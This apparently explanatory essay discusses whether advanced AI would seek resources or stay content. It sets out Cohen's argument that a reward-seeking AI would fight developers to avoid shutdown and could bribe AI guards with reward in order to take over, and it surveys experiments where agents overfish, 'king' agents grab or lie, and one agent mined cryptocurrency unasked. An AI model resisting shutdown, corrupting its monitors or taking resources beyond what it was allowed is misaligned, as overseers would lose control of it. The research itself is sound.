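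Discounting restrains an AI much less when the danger it faces is close, so an AI that wouldn't build a defence against asteroids might still fight its developers. If it discounts future reward at 10 per cent a year and expects a 10 per cent chance each year that its developers will switch it off, its expected total is about 5 years of reward. Removing that threat would raise the total to nearly 10, so it would accept an almost 50 per cent risk of losing everything to do so.

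The third condition is that taking more resources has little downside for the AI. Even an AI that gained only 47 minutes of reward would take more energy if doing so had no downside. Cohen says it is unclear how designers could make an AI treat using energy as bad in itself. They could subtract a penalty from its reward, but an AI that controlled the camera would never receive the penalty. The AI would have to count energy use against a plan when evaluating it, so that controlling the signal didn't remove the penalty.

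Taking more resources could also make the reward less safe. Seizing a power station creates enemies, and a huge construction project can go wrong. Cohen himself says that an AI almost certain of its reward would become wary of doing things nobody had done, such as taking apart its own computer. The same caution might stop it from taking apart the planet. The argument gives good reason to expect an AI that seeks long-term reward to remove threats to that reward, but weaker reason to expect it to use all the energy it can get.

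Some researchers, including Alex Turner in a post the interviewer brings up, reject the idea that AI systems trained with rewards will pursue reward as their goal. A related view is that training selects systems that behave well, much as a breeder selects dogs that perform tricks, and the selected systems need not know that reward exists. Cohen replies that an AI placed in a series of new video games must use the score to learn what to do, so it treats reward as evidence about its goal.

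Cohen's reply works for an AI that must keep learning its goal from a signal, but less well for one whose goals stay fixed after training. He accepts that a chess program would probably never consider that its reward might come from a computer instead of from winning. If advanced AI is more like the chess program, it won't go to great lengths to protect its reward. It also won't wirehead, so Smith would again have to explain why it would give up its present goal.

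### Would developers keep a contented machine?

If a company let an AI make itself content, the AI would stop working. At $2 an hour, running it would cost about $17,500 a year and earn nothing, so most companies would restore an earlier version and train it not to do this again. If 90 out of 100 systems made themselves idle in this way, the company would switch those off and copy the other ten. The systems left in use would be the ones that had chosen not to make themselves content, and competition among developers would strengthen this selection.

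An AI that understood its situation would know that becoming idle could get it switched off. Cohen says that an AI which only hacked its own reward would run that risk, so this would be a poor way to secure long-term reward. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that simple reward-seekers may wirehead and never become superintelligent, because they don't model themselves and so can't protect or improve their hardware. A simple system might therefore stay idle until someone switched it off, but a more capable one would prevent people from doing so.

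Smith's proposal might still help prevent a rebellion. A company could promise to keep running any AI that chose contentment, perhaps on a small, cheap computer. The company would lose the AI's labour, but an AI that believed the promise and discounted the future would have little to gain by fighting. The promise wouldn't deter an AI that cared about the outside world, and an AI that didn't discount the future would still worry about what happened after the company went bankrupt.

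Contentment could also make AI systems unreliable guards. Cohen considers using moderately advanced AIs to watch over a much more advanced one. The more advanced AI could offer to take over and give all its guards the maximum reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse.

### People and their own desires

People can already change what they want in limited ways. Drugs such as semaglutide reduce hunger, and many people take them because they want to lose weight more than they want to eat. As with the smoker's pill, one desire gives a person a reason to weaken another. Far fewer people try to stop wanting things in general. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked, and many people say they would refuse to use it because they want to do things in the real world.

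Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. An AI with equally vague goals might not guard them closely. But drift can lead to wanting more as well as less. Someone who gets used to a larger house, for example, may come to want an even larger one.

None of this explains why Americans use less farmland or less of many metals, since those savings came from higher yields and lighter products.

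## Tests of restraint in AI agents

American farmers could use less land and still grow as much maize, but fishermen who share an overfished lake will soon have no fish left unless someone catches less. Since 2024, researchers have put AI agents in situations like the fishermen's and recorded how much they take.

### The fishing game

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its main scenario, five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program carries out all five decisions at once, then shows everyone who caught what. The agents then talk in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. A run succeeds if the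 fish last for 12 months.

When the lake holds its full 100 tons of fish, the five agents can catch 10 tons each without reducing next month's stock, because the remaining 50 tons double. If each agent catches 12 tons instead, a fifth more, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. Another 12 tons each leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents empty the lake because catching 12 tons each would take 60 tons.

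Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river they all depend on. The researchers tested fifteen models, with five runs of each scenario, and worded the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards cooperation or greed. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other ten models never succeeded, and most used up the resource in the first month or soon after.

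The larger models seem to have done better because they understood the situation better. Piatti and colleagues also tested each model outside the game, and the share of tests in which it chose a sustainable catch when deciding alone explained 92 per cent of the differences in survival time. But no model chose one more than about 30 per cent of the time, so the successful groups depended on discussion. When the researchers removed the monthly conversation from the four best models' games, overuse rose by 22 per cent.

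Cooperation was also easy to disturb. When a newcomer that sought only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In some of the surviving runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

The researchers then tried universalization, the philosophical test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups with this sentence survived four months longer on average. But that amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence also gave the agents the answer to the hardest calculation in the game. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several such prompts and concluded that the improvement came mainly from the number, not from the moral principle. Most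 of the early models apparently emptied the lake because they misjudged how much it could supply.

### Newer models at the lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, a newer Chinese model, survived all 12 months in every run. The smaller models failed again unless they were given the universalization sentence.

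The GPT-4o agents probably held back to leave a margin for safety, not because they were content with less. Each caught only about 71 tons over the year, although it could have caught 120 without harming the lake. Once they learned the limit from the universalization sentence, they caught about 116 tons each.

The wording of the game also affects how models behave. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where rubbish piles up and the housemates have to spend effort removing it. The mathematics stayed the same, but nearly all the models now kept the house liveable for most or all of the year, including several that had emptied the lake in one or two months. Some groups discussed a cleaning rota. Because the same model may seem greedy in one version and responsible in another, a score from one game is weak evidence of a general tendency.

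Mixed groups provide a small test of whether restrained agents can hold back a greedy one. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then cut its catch when the others objected, and the lake survived. When four GPT-4o-mini agents fished with one DeepSeek-V3 agent, the lake collapsed almost at once, before the DeepSeek-V3 agent could persuade any of them. The first result is more hopeful than the earlier example of one expanding system among ninety-nine contented ones because the majority noticed and spoke up, though it also depended on the greedy agent listening.

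Two replications tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that these models did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. found that a fairly small model trained on the output of a large reasoning model could sustain the fishery, whereas the original study had concluded that only the largest models could. If greater capability means better reasoning, these results support Smith's prediction, at least for a game in which overfishing soon hurts the agent that overfishes.

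### When one agent can take everything

The agents at the lake have equal power, but a superintelligence would have far more than anyone around it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) studied unequal power using SovSim, a simulation based on an experiment with human volunteers.

Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In the equal game, each can take up to $30 a round. If at least $12 remains, the remainder then doubles, up to $120; otherwise the pool collapses. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves behind. An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 25 cents ($1 minus 75 cents), while each of the other three loses 75 cents.

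The other three versions give one agent more power. In one, a boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In another, a king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the harshest version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for each of the six models that Borah reports in most detail.

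| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than when the agents had equal power, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o, kept the pool going in every run with a boss but in none with a king.

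Most of the kings hurt themselves too. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $20, and the pool refills completely. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 and ends the game, so it gains $5 now and gives up about $20 in every later round. GPT-4o-mini, as king, took 96 per cent of the remainder on average. Yet when Borah quizzed the same model about the king game, it chose a sustainable amount every time. All six models also scored at least 92 per cent on questions that offered a choice between an immediate gain and a larger total over several rounds, though most of them did not follow the better plan as king.

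The successful kings are more informative about contentment. Borah shows one surviving run each for GPT-4o and o3, and in both the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. This was good strategy, since money left in the pool would double only if there was another round. But it suggests that these kings had held back earlier to get more income later. An agent at its bliss point would have had no reason to take more because the game was ending.

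### Does reasoning make models greedier?

In a public-goods game, a player never gains within a single round by taking less for itself. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every one of 15 rounds. Each agent could keep its tokens or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was shared equally among its members. If all seven belong to the same fund, a token put in returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Agents could also choose between two funds, only one of which let members reward and punish one another.

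The reasoning models mostly contributed less than the other models. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 of its 20 tokens on average, while Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed 18.7. People contributed 18.3 in the experiment the game was based on. The models that cooperated most often explained their choices by the benefit to the group, whereas o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The prompts had not told the agents to maximise their payoffs or pursue any other goal.

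*Corrupted by Reasoning* compares models that differ in other ways besides how much they reason. The first study in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by testing only GPT-4o. In a one-round game with groups of four, the model cooperated much less when it had to write out its reasoning step by step. It also cooperated less when it had to reconsider its first answer.

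However, some of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' own results don't support the idea that more reasoning always means less giving. When they ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, so it might be due to chance.

By 2026 the contrast between reasoning and other models had largely disappeared, with both kinds acting selfishly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal therefore earns an extra point whatever the other player does. In games played only once, all the modern models betrayed their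 partners nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the models that betrayed their partners were also following instructions.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved.

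| Rule added to the game | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can choose on the players' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that pay players for cooperating | 80% |

In a simulation where the best-earning models gradually replaced the others, the last three figures rose to about 99 or 100 per cent. The models usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. Like a carbon price, these rules changed which choice earned the most without changing anyone's goals.

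This helps explain why reasoning improved the results in GovSim and worsened them in public-goods games. An agent that empties the lake has no fish to catch next month, so thinking ahead gives it a reason to stop. But an agent loses nothing by keeping its tokens in a one-round game, and it can work that out by thinking carefully. Better reasoning seems to make a model better at finding the choice that serves the goal it has adopted, which fits the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

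One experiment fits this account less well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as perfect play would have, while the less capable o3-mini managed 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent. Across eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance.

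To find the cause, the researchers had software do half of the job. When the software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95 per cent of perfect play. When the software made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models withheld information for no benefit. That may be right for o3, but it doesn't easily explain o3-mini, which answered about 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, yet whose performance dropped from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests. o3-mini might have been willing to share but coped badly with so many messages. In either case, an instruction to serve the group did not guarantee that a capable model would do so.

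### When there is not enough for everyone

In the fishing and pool games, the resource can support everybody indefinitely if the agents are careful. Two experiments from 2026 used newer models and made the resource scarcer.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four electricity users with surplus power by day and a shortage at night. Each agent could store power privately, add to a shared reserve, draw from the reserve or cut its own demand. Each was instructed to keep its own supply going, and the agents couldn't communicate. The reserve renewed itself, but only up to a maximum rate, and running it too low damaged its capacity.

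The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, each in groups of four copies. All three preserved the reserve when the group's demand was at or below the maximum rate of renewal, and overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that rate. In the 20 per cent case, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum rate, roughly what they needed, so they did little to adjust to the shortage. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it renewed fastest, and the same agents later had less power.

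Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even users who cared only about their own supply would have kept the reserve going if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The agents behaved as if they valued future rounds much less than that.

Keeping the lights on is close to a satiable goal, because a user with enough electricity for the night gains little from more. The agents still exhausted the reserve, because their modest needs added up to more than it could supply. To avoid this, even agents with limited needs would have to cut back when supplies ran short, and these mostly didn't.

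In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents fish in a version of GovSim where each needs 7 units a round to stay in the game. They can propose laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them, and any law that passes binds everyone from then on. The laws can limit catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each.

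When the lake could sustain a catch of 50 units and the group needed only 35, 52.5 per cent of runs without laws lasted to the end with no one starving, compared with 75 per cent of runs with laws. That difference could be chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, less than the five agents needed, the shares were 0 per cent without laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

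Four agents could have lived on 28 units, so expelling one early would have saved the rest. The agents often proposed this but almost always voted it down. In a separate test of one such law, 8 per cent of votes were in favour when a preview named the agent it would remove, compared with 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the bill turned out to remove another agent, but 3 per cent of the time when it removed Qwen itself.

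Falling birth rates limit human populations without anyone having to leave, but these agents found no equally painless way to reduce their numbers. When Rehm started the group with 100 units in a common treasury, the success rate rose to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all the successful runs ended with all five members still present. Letting the models reason at greater length raised the success rate to the same level, but always by expelling members.

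Rehm also found that adding one sentence to the prompt could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Self-sacrifice that depends so heavily on wording is hardly a fixed trait of the model. Most of the models in both experiments are also small or mid-sized, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might behave differently.

### Agents that seek resources unasked

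In all these games, the researchers offered the agents a resource and asked how much they wanted. People fear that a superintelligence would seek resources nobody had offered it, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In March 2026, news outlets reported that ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, had used computing power to mine cryptocurrency during its training without being told to. The incident shows that an agent can use resources in ways nobody requested, but a single case can't show whether this becomes more or less common as agents improve.

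To find that out, researchers would have to give models of different sizes or generations the same opportunities. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt, but it asked models questions instead of giving them opportunities to act. Larger models more often gave answers that expressed a wish to acquire resources. This is the opposite of what Smith expects, but those models are several generations old, and their answers don't show how they would act. They might have picked up such answers from stories about ambitious machines.

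SovSim records what its agents did, although they were invited to take money. In the game with an honest king, GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of the remainder on average. The larger GPT-4o took much less (30 per cent), as Smith would predict, but the newer GPT-5 took slightly more than GPT-4o (38 per cent). Three models from one company in one game are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

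### What developers' rules require

Developers also try to produce restraint directly by writing rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which the magazine THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. An agent that ran out of computing time halfway through a job would presumably have to stop and report this, even if it could find spare servers elsewhere.

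Both rules concern permission more than quantity. A model could follow them while running on a million chips, as long as its owner had approved every one. The rules could therefore prevent an AI from seizing a power station, which is the main fear, but they don't reduce the sector's electricity use or require a model to seek fewer resources.

There is little evidence so far on how well models comply. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training when the draft was published. The Claude models in the experiments above all came out before Anthropic published its constitution, and the games didn't test for unauthorised behaviour because the rules allowed everything the agents took. A direct test would give an agent a job and a fixed budget, leave extra resources within reach, and count how often it exceeded the budget under different instructions.

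Even perfect compliance in such a test would not show why the agent complied. An agent might take less than it could for any of the reasons below, and it would respond differently to new circumstances depending on which one applies.

| Reason for taking less | When the agent would take more |
|---|---|
| It wants the resource to last | In the final round, or when the supply doesn't depend on what it leaves |
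| It cares about the other users | When nobody else needs the resource |
| It obeys a rule | When someone lifts the rule |
| It has enough | Never, as long as its needs stay the same |

The kings that waited until the last round fit the first row. Smith's argument depends on the fourth, and none of these games tests for it separately from the others. A test of it would have to offer an agent more of something it could use, with nothing to lose by taking it, no rule against taking it, nobody else who needed it and no later round to save it for. Cooperative and obedient agents would be free to accept the offer, and only a contented agent would have no reason to accept.

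The instructions would also have to change. Telling an agent to maximise its points gives it a goal it can never satisfy, so its behaviour reveals little about what it would want if it could choose. A model with no goal may turn down extra resources only because it has no use for them, and then start collecting them as soon as someone gives it an ambitious job.
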